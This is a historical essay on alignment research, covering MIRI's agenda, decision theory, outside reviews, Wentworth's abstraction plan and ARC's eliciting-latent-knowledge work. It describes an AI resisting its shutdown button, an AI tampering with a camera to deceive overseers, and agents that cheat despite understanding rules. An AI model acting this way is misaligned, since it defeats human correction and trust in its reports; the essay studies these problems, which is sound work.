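Yudkowsky expected each true answer to fit on a page once people had cleared up their confusions. He also thought philosophers worked so differently from him that he could infer little about his own chances from their failures. Wei Dai pointed out that a short answer can be very hard to find. For example, the answer to whether P equals NP, an unsolved problem in computer science, is just yes or no.

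Another participant doubted that anyone had to solve these problems first. Developers could instead build AI that leaves people in control, or that aims at what people would choose after thinking for longer. There are usually many ways to do something, so it would be surprising if all of them needed the same impossible step. Practice has supported this so far, since language models use words like "honest" competently even though philosophers still argue about them. But people can correct these models, and Wei Dai was worried about an AI whose mistakes would be permanent.

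In the same discussion he described a future in which AI advanced in spurts as its architecture changed. Because safety work depends on the architecture, researchers would have to develop new methods after each advance, while less careful developers deployed the new systems immediately. This scenario adds a mechanism to Legg's point about designs and describes the following decade well, although some methods, such as training on human comparisons, carried over between architectures.

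In *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* (2012), Wei Dai observed that the critics couldn't agree on what SIAI should do instead. Their suggestions included computer security, better laws, uploading and AIs that only answer questions. He admitted that he tended to be more optimistic about technologies he knew less about, which might explain his own preference for uploading and intelligence amplification.

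One reply showed why this disagreement didn't help SIAI's case. Suppose three critics each shortlist ten projects out of 10,000, and each shortlist contains the one right project and nine random ones. The shortlists cover at most 28 projects, so the critics will almost certainly all reject any particular wrong project. But if each critic then picks a favourite at random from their own shortlist, the chance that all three pick the right project is one in 1,000.

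Another commenter predicted that the alternatives would arrive much sooner than Friendly AI, because Friendly AI depended on almost everything else, including enough neurology to specify what a human is. But uploading is still out of reach, and nobody has produced the generation of geniuses that Wei Dai hoped would solve the problem.

In his 2025 post, he makes a different argument, that the plan was bad even if alignment was easy. A small team would have had to rely on its own controversial philosophy and would probably have missed some hidden dangers. If it had succeeded anyway, a few people would have held enormous power without most of the world's consent. The plan also encouraged competitors, including DeepMind and OpenAI. One defender replied that any group building such an AI would face most of these problems, and that the plan's supporters had only ever claimed the alternatives were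 worse.

In the replies to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, another participant thought someone might have been able to foresee the technical difficulty too. People already knew that minds are complex and hard to read, and that nobody understood what values are or how intelligence works. The participant wasn't sure whether this would have justified much confidence. Legg's comment shows that at least one person drew roughly the right conclusion at the time, from a few sentences of reasoning.

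### Who was right about both

Hard problems usually aren't solved soon, so these critics deserve only modest credit for predicting that this one wouldn't be. SIAI's plan depended on the theory coming before powerful AI. Aaronson and the mathematician on LessWrong thought powerful AI was also far off. If they had been right, a theory that took a hundred years might still have come in time, and there would have been little reason to worry.

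Legg expected alignment theory to progress slowly and AI to progress quickly. In a 2011 interview he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, which now looks like one of the best long-range forecasts anyone made about the field. His forecast about Friendliness was the best of this group for the same reason. Wei Dai's explanation of why safety work would keep falling behind was second best, although his argument from the history of philosophy remains untested.

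None of the early forecasters who expected the theory to come late said when it would be ready, so their record doesn't help us judge whether it will arrive in 2035 or 2300.

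## MIRI's research programmes from 2013 to 2020

In October 2013 Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, to ask what the institute was doing and why. He brought two researchers who shared many of his doubts: Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in machine learning, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. MIRI had made technical research its main work that year, but nobody in the conversation estimated how long the theory of Friendly AI would take.

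### Estimates in the 2013 conversation

In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky doubted that MIRI could go to an unconcerned AGI project "30 years from now" and hand over results that would make its AI safe. He thought it might take another 50 years of research to get useful work out of an AI that had evolved its own methods of rewriting itself. He also thought an AI that answered questions without having goals might be possible, but would take about 50 years longer than Friendly AI. When Amodei suggested that people could spend 100 years on a problem like that, Yudkowsky said he usually figured 200, because there was very little people couldn't do in 200 years.

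Yudkowsky's figures are more useful as difficulty rankings. They don't forecast when the theory would be finished, since the 30 years was a passing illustration and the 50-year figures are additions to a total he never gave. Steinhardt had described a system that understood English as well as people do and simply answered questions. Within ten years developers had chatbots that answered questions in fluent English, while nobody had a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that he meant something much more powerful, and that nobody knows whether the chatbots have goals, but the useful question-answerer still came first by a wide margin.

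Yudkowsky also expected that 10% of the work on Friendly AI would go into what he called a meta-utility function, a rule by which the AI works out what to value. The other 90% would go into building the rest of the AI so that the rule kept working as the AI improved itself. In 2004 he had said that keeping a goal fixed was straightforward and that choosing it was harder. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because the amount of work isn't the same as its difficulty, but his view of where the effort would go had changed a lot.

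He also told the others that Löb's theorem was not a big obstacle to AI and would probably turn out to be irrelevant. He valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to work on, and he had found it extremely hard to isolate any such problem from Friendly AI as a whole. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times but had still assumed he meant a small obstacle that every AI would have to overcome. Anyone who judged MIRI's progress by its theorems could easily have made the same mistake.

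### Whether safety had to come first

Yudkowsky thought that designers had to build safety in from the start. He thought someone who began with a Friendly design could use many methods within it, but he was much more pessimistic about adding Friendliness to a finished AI. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, whose designers choose a different architecture because they need guarantees about its behaviour. Muehlhauser also said that the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". This was a good forecast, and it meant that MIRI was knowingly working on a different kind of system from the one it expected to arrive first.

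Amodei asked whether it would be unsafe for a Friendly AI to include a general vision system that Google had built out of a neural network, if nobody could tell exactly what was happening inside it. Such systems soon became ordinary. Yudkowsky was mostly happy with including one, as long as the network only supplied beliefs. He worried about learned components that chose actions, especially actions that changed the AI itself.

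His reason was that "reality bites back" against false beliefs. If an AI comes to think that objects fall upward, its predictions fail, and the healthy parts of the system can detect the error. But if an accident changes a tenth of its values, no failed prediction reveals the error to the other nine-tenths. An AI could therefore become extremely capable without its values improving at all.

Steinhardt thought testing could do more than Yudkowsky allowed. Yudkowsky accepted that if a thousand draws from a barrel produce no failures, the next draw from the same barrel will probably be fine. But he argued that an AI that becomes superintelligent is operating in conditions it has never met, so its earlier good behaviour is like draws from a different barrel. Steinhardt answered that the world changes all the time, and an AI that couldn't cope with change would never become superintelligent. Amodei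 similarly suspected that many potentially dangerous AIs would fail first because they misunderstood the world. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work to be safe, but he saw no reason to think that was enough.

The cheating agents of 2026 support Yudkowsky on this last point, since they are very capable and still break rules they understand. He was less well informed about machine learning. He said neural networks were still around "but they lost, right?", and Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky then distinguished the newer networks from the old ones and said people now preferred methods with theoretical justifications and transparent internals. Over the next decade the field went in nearly the opposite direction.

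Steinhardt also expected companies to work on learning values from people, because they would want AI to do things that are hard to specify by hand. He mentioned programs that watched an expert drive and inferred the driver's goals, which Yudkowsky had not heard of as a form of reinforcement learning. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on the meta-utility problem, Steinhardt didn't know of anyone. Yudkowsky said he believed that would still be true in 30 years. Four years later, Christiano and his colleagues published their method for learning from human comparisons, and companies soon adopted it. The method falls far short of what Yudkowsky wanted, but it addresses how an AI can acquire a goal that nobody has written down, and there was a commercial reason to develop it.

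Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was too hard for any small team to solve with pure theory. He wanted a large community of academics to take it on once they had better AI to help them and to experiment on. Yudkowsky had doubts about this plan because he couldn't picture how everyone might learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody building an unfriendly one five years earlier, and neither man had an answer to the other's objection.

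### A shutdown button for an agent

Toward the end, Yudkowsky and Steinhardt tried to formalize part of the problem. Yudkowsky wanted a self-modifying agent that would keep its shutdown button. If an AI's goal is to stack red blocks as high as possible, switching it off will leave the stack shorter, so the AI has a reason to remove the button or stop someone from pressing it.

Steinhardt first suggested wrapping any program in code that periodically reads an input and stops if the input is a one. Yudkowsky objected that the wrapper constrained only that machine, and that the AI would build another machine without it as soon as it could. Steinhardt then proposed an agent that builds the highest stack it can, subject to always shutting down when a light in the sky comes on. That agent would leave its own shutdown code alone, but it would also stop people from turning on the light, since its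 instructions don't require it to let them.

They agreed that the remaining problem was hard. Steinhardt thought it depended on several other problems that researchers should solve first, such as how an AI should represent itself as part of the world. MIRI researchers published a formal treatment of it in 2015 under the name "corrigibility", but found no fully satisfactory solution.

### The agent foundations agenda

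Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out MIRI's technical agenda at the end of 2014, and it later became known as agent foundations. It covered how to specify values and how to make an AI tolerate its designers' errors, but most of the early work went into what MIRI called highly reliable agent design. The aim was to describe, completely and from first principles, how an ideal agent should reason and act. There were four main topics:

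- how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent itself
- how it should make decisions when other agents can predict it or are running copies of it
- how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it hasn't had time to prove or disprove
- how it can trust a successor that is smarter than it is

The researchers usually assumed unlimited computing power, because they wanted to find the right answer before looking for a fast way to approximate it. Yudkowsky compared skipping this step to building a theorem-prover without knowing how an ideal one would work.

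A well-known earlier attempt was AIXI, an idealised agent described by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. AIXI considers every computable world that fits its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. But it treats itself as outside the world, so it can't predict that dropping an anvil on its computer would end its calculations. MIRI wanted a description of an agent without gaps like this. The problem of self-trust led to the work on tiling agents, and the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements led to logical induction. Decision theory was further along, because people had been discussing it on LessWrong since 2009 and seemed to have a solution.

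### Counterfactual mugging

According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem of counterfactual mugging on 19 March 2009. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly and never lies, tells you it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails.

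If you pay, you simply lose $100, since the coin has already landed and nothing else will happen. But suppose you could choose how to respond before the toss. Being someone who pays is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. So you would want to be someone who pays, right up to the moment when you have to do it.

Agents that follow either of the two standard theories refuse to pay at that moment. Causal decision theory chooses the action with the best effects, and evidential decision theory chooses the action that would be the best news. Under both theories, the agent first updates on the fact that the coin landed tails, and paying then has no benefit. But as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, either kind of agent would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked beforehand. An AI with this conflict has a reason to rewrite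 itself before the toss. MIRI cared about this problem because self-modification is risky, and an AI that already approves of its future decisions has less reason to attempt it.

### The updateless answer

Wei Dai proposed a solution that August in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009). He asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision program, S. S receives an input X, which contains all the AI's memories and observations, and must return an output Y. The physical world is like a larger program that runs S in one or more places. Choosing Y therefore determines what happens wherever S, or anything logically equivalent to S, receives the same input.

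S gives each possible output the value

V(Y) = Σ P_Y(E) × U(E),

where E is a possible history of everything the AI cares about, P_Y(E) is how likely that history would be if S returned Y, and U(E) is how good it is. S then returns the output with the highest value. It never discards the possibility that the coin landed the other way, so this approach became known as updateless decision theory.

In the mugging, Omega runs its own model of S to make the prediction. If S pays, the model probably pays too, and the AI gains $10,000 in the histories where the coin lands heads. Omega doesn't even have to be very accurate. Suppose it predicts payment with probability *p* for an AI that pays and *q* for one that refuses. Paying is better whenever

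½ × 10,000 × (*p* − *q*) > ½ × 100,

which means that *p* only has to exceed *q* by one percentage point.

Wei Dai also tried an ordinary problem, because an agent that never updates might seem unable to learn. Someone draws balls one at a time from an urn holding five red and five white balls, and before each draw the AI gives the probability that the ball will be red. The AI gets the best average score by answering with the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. A normal Bayesian would give the same answers after updating, while the updateless AI finds them by working out which response to each possible history does best overall.

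A revision in early 2010 made the agent choose its responses to all possible inputs together. This helped copies of an agent coordinate when they receive different inputs.

Wei Dai had begun thinking along these lines because of puzzles about what to conclude from one's own existence when there may be many similar observers. His theory appeared to handle those puzzles, the mugging, and cooperation between two identical agents. It also gave the answer he wanted in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. An updateless agent takes only the closed box and usually gets the million.

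In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares presented a related theory to philosophers, called functional decision theory. In this theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function that others, such as the predictor, may also be computing. In one of their cases, both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, so you can see the million before you choose. They argued that you should still leave the $1,000, because people who do so end up richer. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replied that the rational choice is to take both boxes, since you are then certain to get $1,000 more. People who choose this way seldom find a million in the box, but Schwarz sees that as a case of a predictor rewarding irrational people.

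### The problems that followed

The 2009 proposal had gaps from the beginning. It relied on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to determine what would follow from each choice, and Wei Dai called how to build one an open problem. Another gap was how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. In the discussion under the post, someone described two people who each design an AI, after which the AIs play one round of the prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code. The commenter asked whether people who would betray each other in that game should program their AIs to do the same. The participants didn't find a clear answer.

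By 2023 Wei Dai no longer knew whether the approach was on the right track. He thought it had replaced one major open problem with many. He listed seven that he had been trying to solve, or hoping others would solve, before he mostly moved on to other questions.

One of them concerns agents that care especially about themselves. Suppose a machine is going to copy you tonight. Today you might want the two copies to share everything equally, but tomorrow each copy may prefer to keep things for itself. The updateless theory avoids this conflict by assuming that agents don't favour themselves in this way. People apparently do, so an AI meant to act on human values needs some way to handle that preference.

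Another problem is what "if" means to an agent that knows its own code. The agent asks what would follow if a particular program returned a particular answer, but the program's output is a mathematical fact. Supposing a different output is a bit like supposing that 7 is even, and ordinary logic lets you derive anything from a false assumption of that kind. A theory that compares the consequences of different outputs needs a principled way to handle such assumptions, and no definition has won general acceptance.

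The updateless agents can also do worse than their old-fashioned rivals. Take a large population in which 99% of the agents are updateless and 1% follow causal decision theory, and nobody can tell which are which. They meet in random pairs for one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Say that two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its victim gets 0. Each updateless agent reasons that its choice also settles what nearly all its opponents will do, so it cooperates. The average scores are:

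- updateless agents: 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 0 = 2.97
- causal agents: 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96

A causal agent in this population would do worse if it became updateless, which is a difficulty for a theory whose main appeal was that agents who follow it do better.

In the discussion of Wei Dai's list, one person compared the causal agents to a cheat whom everybody trusts, and thought this was little evidence of which theory was right. Another thought the game favoured the smaller group. Wei Dai answered that a few updateless agents among many causal agents gain nothing from being rare, because the causal agents all defect. A researcher with a newer theory thought it would eventually deal with most of the seven problems, but admitted during the exchange that some of the claims about this case had been wrong.

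Work on a confusing subject often produces more questions than answers, and the questions are valuable. Wei Dai's list is much more precise than anything available in 2009. But anyone who estimated the remaining work in 2009 by counting the problems then known would have greatly underestimated it.

### What outside reviewers found in 2016

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, made the most careful outside assessment of this research. It was considering giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. MIRI submitted what it regarded as five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, to gauge what further hires might add.

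Four of the results dealt with uncertainty about mathematics and one with reasoning about similar programs. The reviewers included Amodei, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Christopher Olah, four technical advisers on AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, formerly of FHI and by then in charge of the foundation's work on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

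The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on a theorem-prover that reasons about itself. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years.

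The sample of papers was small, and the panel wasn't fully independent. Amodei and Steinhardt had already argued with Yudkowsky about his approach in 2013. Christiano had collaborated with MIRI and was the most optimistic of the four, perhaps because he had thought about the subject for longest. No outside academic saw logical induction, the strongest of the five results, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential.

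MIRI (2016) called the criticisms reasonable on the whole and said it had expected most of them. It had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. Its best point was that two of the papers the reviewers thought unimportant had led directly to logical induction. Either MIRI had explained the papers badly, or their importance was very hard to judge from the papers alone.

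Later events partly vindicated it. In 2017 an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety sent Open Philanthropy a very positive review of logical induction. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), the review was a large part of the reason for its new grant of $3.75 million over three years. Its first grant, of $500,000, was partly to recognise MIRI's early work in describing the alignment problem. When it made the new grant, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical because of the balance of its advisers' views, but it had a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable.

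The reviewers had probably underrated the quality of the mathematics, but their judgment about its usefulness has held up much better. Developers built all the leading systems of the following decade with deep learning, and no developer is known to have used logical induction or functional decision theory to make one safer.

### Dewey's one-in-ten estimate

In 2017 Dewey said that he found MIRI's case for highly reliable agent design hard to state precisely, even after many conversations. As he understood it, MIRI's argument was that designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and that even small mistakes in a powerful AI could be catastrophic. He agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they had no description of how it works that made them confident in it. But he doubted that MIRI's research would produce such a description.

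He had found no case in which a complete theory of this kind had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI was the obvious candidate, but he could report only that two accomplished researchers found it inspiring. The theories might be far too demanding to apply, or might use concepts that didn't fit how the first advanced systems worked. Few AI researchers supported the approach, although several had taken up other MIRI ideas, including corrigibility.

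Dewey also thought it would be better to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrated or approved of, and to check with them in unfamiliar situations. The AI wouldn't need a perfect model of human judgment. Christiano had argued that an AI could infer from even a vague model that people don't want it to kill them, and that an AI that is roughly right will ask questions and accept correction, so its errors should shrink.

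Dewey thought that if the theory matured while researchers did little other alignment work, it had about a 20% chance of significantly helping them build aligned AI when advanced systems first became possible. He put the chance at about 10% once he allowed for other research. He still wanted to fund some work on the theory because hardly anyone else would, and he thought MIRI was about the right size.

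Soares replied that he did not expect an AI's code to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought a system with a serious design flaw would most likely not work. He worried about choices that look small at the start and become very hard to undo. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still have security holes because of it. He hoped basic theory would help people avoid such choices, much as the work of Turing and Shannon had helped later engineers. When Dewey asked which failures each topic would prevent, Soares said that open problems usually didn't correspond one-to-one with kinds of failure.

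This is a respectable argument for basic research, though it makes the research very hard to evaluate from outside. The argument also assumes that AI will have designers who choose how it represents things, as C's designers chose how to store text. No one at an AI company chooses how a language model represents a plan.

Dewey's estimate looks about right so far. Learning from people became the standard approach, and the theory went unused. But developers have followed only part of his recommendation. He wanted AI to learn steps of reasoning that people endorse, rather than be rewarded for results and left to find its own way of getting them. Much of the training behind today's agents rewards results, and it has produced some cheating that approving each step might have prevented.

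### The private programme of 2017

MIRI was already changing direction. In May 2016 it had announced a second agenda, about systems descended from existing machine learning, and in 2017 it started a more ambitious programme that it mostly kept secret. MIRI (2020) describes an attempt to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" and to work out parts of thinking that people could easily inspect. Soares hoped for a practical way to build alignable AI without relying on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train neural networks.

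In effect, MIRI accepted the critics' view that its theory had to connect with something people could build, but disagreed with them about what that would be. If training produces minds that nobody understands, one solution is to find another way to make them. This search was the most direct attempt since 2000 to put the institute's original strategy into practice, and it had far more money behind it. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 and slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, when some of the money went on moving staff during the pandemic. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records another grant of about $2.65 million over two years.

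At the end of 2019 MIRI felt it was making steady progress, though the concrete results were disappointing. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left and others tried to rescue parts of the research.

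Soares said MIRI stopped partly because the work was too slow. He saw the field as "working under a deadline", set by when he expected AGI to arrive, so a promising but slow project was not worth continuing. MIRI used its target date as one should be used, comparing its progress with the time it thought was left and giving up on the plan after about three and a half years. The early plans had lingered or changed without any such comparison. Most of the work remains unpublished, so outsiders can't tell which of Soares's three explanations is correct, and other researchers can't learn much from what was probably the best-funded attempt to replace machine learning with something safer.

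### From research to policy

MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans and explaining its views to other researchers. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The institute now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people until they understood how to make it safe. Failing that, it wanted them to prepare the legal and technical means to stop that progress later.

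Bourgon gave two main reasons. MIRI had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Politicians and the public were also surprisingly willing to listen. He thought a policy effort was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan MIRI knew of.

Most of MIRI's researchers took part in a poll in autumn 2023, and their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had talked about projects 30 years away. Even if neither number is very precise, the time available seemed to have shrunk by about 21 years over that decade, and the theory had not come nearly that much closer.

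One MIRI staff member disagreed with the change. They thought research was still what the institute did best, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than appeals to the public.

By 2023, Yudkowsky and Soares had come to believe that people at current levels of intelligence shouldn't attempt technical alignment at all. They wanted humanity to enhance its own intelligence first, for instance through uploading, and leave alignment to the enhanced people. This was much the same position as that of Wei Dai, who had urged SIAI in 2004 to publicise the dangers of AI and prepare for ways of making people smarter.

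### What lasted

The programme that failed in 2020 was the private one, and agent foundations research continued alongside it. MIRI singled out two frameworks its researchers published that year. One of them, Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, drops the usual assumption that the line between an agent and its environment is fixed. A researcher can then describe the same situation with the line in different places, for example around a whole company or one of its departments.

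Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, is a framework for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a list of possible worlds, and many of the guarantees about its behaviour hold only if the real world is on the list. An agent in a world much bigger than its memory can't meet that condition. An infra-Bayesian agent can use hypotheses that describe only some features of the world, and it plans for the worst case among the worlds that fit them. Kosoy and others have since applied the framework to several old problems in decision theory, including counterfactual mugging. In 2023 Demski and a colleague were trying to build an updateless agent on top of logical induction, and in 2025 and 2026 he worked on trust between successive agents.

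Corrigibility has probably had the widest influence of any topic on the 2014 agenda. Researchers at universities and AI companies took up the question of how to make an AI accept correction and now study it in language models, mostly without MIRI's mathematics. Functional decision theory has a small following, mainly outside philosophy departments. Dewey knew a few philosophers who had studied MIRI's decision theory seriously and considered it an important advance, but most philosophers have not adopted it.

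MIRI gave up the aim that had connected this work, which was to produce a complete account of a reliable agent that someone could use to build one. In 2016 Soares wanted funding for nine core researchers and four to eight others. By 2025 MIRI's own technical research had ended, and the other groups still working on agent foundations had fewer people combined than the team he had hoped to build.

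## Dated plans of the 2020s

In December 2021, a year after MIRI gave up its private programme, the independent researcher John Wentworth and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published new plans for alignment theory within days of each other. Paul Christiano had founded ARC that year after leading alignment research at OpenAI. In July 2023, OpenAI set a deadline for solving the whole alignment problem. All three plans included dates, most of which have passed or soon will.

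### Wentworth's theory of abstraction

In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2021) proposed to clear up basic confusions about what agents are, and then build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. He gave this a better than even chance of working in time, although he put the median arrival of AGI only 10 to 15 years away. He expected the field to have a workable paradigm, meaning an agreed set of questions and tools, in about five years. He said the five-year figure came from eyeballing the rate of progress and a gut feeling about how much was missing.

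MIRI had made slow progress on similar questions, and Wentworth thought this was because it had asked how to design an AI with certain guarantees. He wanted a general theory of agents that also covered bacteria, companies and trained networks. He saw MIRI's tiling problem, which was about one proof system trusting another, as a first model of evolution, in which things copy themselves with small errors. Researchers could check such a theory against real organisms, which was a good answer to the complaint that MIRI's theories were never tested against a real system.

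The central idea was natural abstraction. When two molecules of a gas in a box collide, any uncertainty about their velocities grows, so an observer soon can't predict anything about the gas beyond what follows from its energy, volume and number of molecules. This is as true for a superintelligence as for a person, so very different minds should end up describing the gas with the same few numbers. If trees, people and human values are natural in this sense too, researchers could hope to find those concepts inside a trained network and direct the AI at the one they chose. Wentworth compared a tool for measuring abstractions to the thermometer, which let researchers turn vague questions about heat into experiments.

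His main mathematical result so far is the "natural latent", which he presented in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023). Roughly, a quantity Λ is a natural latent of two parts of a system if it meets two conditions:

- once you know Λ, knowing one part doesn't help you predict the other
- you can work out Λ from either part alone

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. You can measure it in either half of the box, and once you know it, the details of one half give you almost no help in predicting the details of the other. Unlike his earlier definitions, this one still works when the conditions hold only approximately.

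### What the yearly reviews reported

Wentworth has reviewed the plan around the end of every year. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he said he had privately expected it to take eight years, with about three for the core theory and five for getting the theory to work in practice. The better than even chance he had stated was more cautious, to allow for unpleasant surprises. David Lorell worked with him on the later stages.

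| Year | What Wentworth expected | What he reported a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Efficient algorithms for finding abstractions, ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022 | This "basically didn't happen"; conferences and training other researchers had taken up much of his time |
| 2022 | Seven more years of work; a 40% chance that the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks within one or two years | Natural latents; nothing about either estimate |
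| 2023 | Possibly a simple product, if experiments with an image generator succeeded | Three to four months on an image editor that didn't work very well and taught them little |
| 2024 | A less than 50% chance of a good outcome; a need to become three to four times as productive | Some further work on natural latents and a search for the next basic idea; nothing about productivity |
| 2025 | No timetable | Next review due around the end of 2026 |

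By *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on a paradigm. If we count the 40% guess as wrong, its Brier score is a respectable 0.16. The five-year forecast, due in December 2026, did worse. Wentworth had said that by then he would at least have a workable paradigm himself, even if nobody joined him. But in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) he called natural latents a first foothold and said that he and Lorell still had to find the next one. The three years he had privately allowed for the core theory ended with 2024.

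His reports are unusually frank, but they are hard to use as measurements. He called the image editor "a pretty major mistake". In 2022 he wrote that an experiment on an image network had worked quite well, and in 2024 that the image editor had not. When a reader asked about this, he explained that the earlier network was small and trained on handwritten digits, and that the two results were about equally good. He had raised his standard for success from moving anything in the picture naturally to moving one person's head.

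One reader of the 2025 review thought Wentworth was making little progress given how close he had said he was. The reader suspected him of jumping from a few examples to a general theory, and doubted that concepts like love and humour would be natural for an AI, since they may depend on how human minds are built. That would be a serious problem for a plan that relies on finding human values among the AI's own concepts. Wentworth thought that he and Lorell had achieved far more than he would have expected in 2020 from two people.

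He was also unsure how much time they had. In 2024 he guessed that the excitement about AI models trained to reason at length was overblown. In that case, he thought, AGI was perhaps ten years away, and another "AI winter", a collapse in interest and funding, was likely within about a year. That collapse did not happen. If the excitement was justified, he thought that AI might be able to improve itself within two or three years, and that any good outcome would then probably require giving much of the alignment research to AI.

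### Eliciting latent knowledge

ARC began with a narrower problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that protects a diamond by controlling all the machinery of a secure building. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and picks a sequence whose footage people like. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there.

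Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. For example, an AI might predict camera footage that people would approve of, but to predict that footage, it must in some sense have worked out that someone would tamper with the camera.

The obvious method is to ask the AI about simple cases where people know what happened, reward correct answers, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two ways an AI could learn to give the rewarded answers. A "direct translator" looks up what the AI believes and puts it into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. Both give the same answers in the simple cases, so the training data can't distinguish them. But when someone tampers with the camera without leaving visible signs, the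 simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Yudkowsky's smiley-face argument against Hibbard had the same form, but the ELK version is harder to fix by adding data, because people can't label the cases that matter. Even one wrong label in the training data makes the problem worse, because the human simulator copies the mistake and so fits the data better than the honest reporter does.

Translation can be easy if one knows the AI's concepts. Suppose the AI keeps a record of what is at every point in space, and a person wants to know whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. A short program could find the diamond's coordinates and check which description fits. It is harder to get training to find the right translation when nobody knows how the AI represents the world.

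ARC worked on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a possible AI for which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. This AI has to be possible, but it can be unlikely. The standard is very demanding, but it let specialists agree on when a proposal had failed, which they could never do with coherent extrapolated volition. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC invited outsiders to try. According to Longterm Wiki, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Nobody has found a method that survives every counterexample.

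Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to either solving the problem or understanding what makes it difficult. Such a forecast is very hard to get wrong, since success and a well-understood failure both count.

ARC changed its approach before the date arrived. In November 2022 Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which means looking for an explanation of why, in ordinary cases, the AI predicts that the diamond will stay visible, and raising an alarm whenever it makes the same prediction for a different reason. The AI wouldn't have to answer any questions, but researchers would need a formal account of what it means to explain a network's behaviour. ARC published its first attempt at such an account the same month.

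### Explanations that can beat testing

For the next two years ARC's work was hard to evaluate from outside, because ARC had no agreed test of a good explanation. It adopted one in 2025. *Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) states that an explanation of a network should let a computer predict the network's average behaviour at least as well as running the network on random inputs would.

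This matters most for rare disasters. Suppose a detector classes an AI's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds once in a million runs. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find this out. Someone who understood the network well enough to know that the conditions were independent could estimate each one separately, with about three million runs in total.

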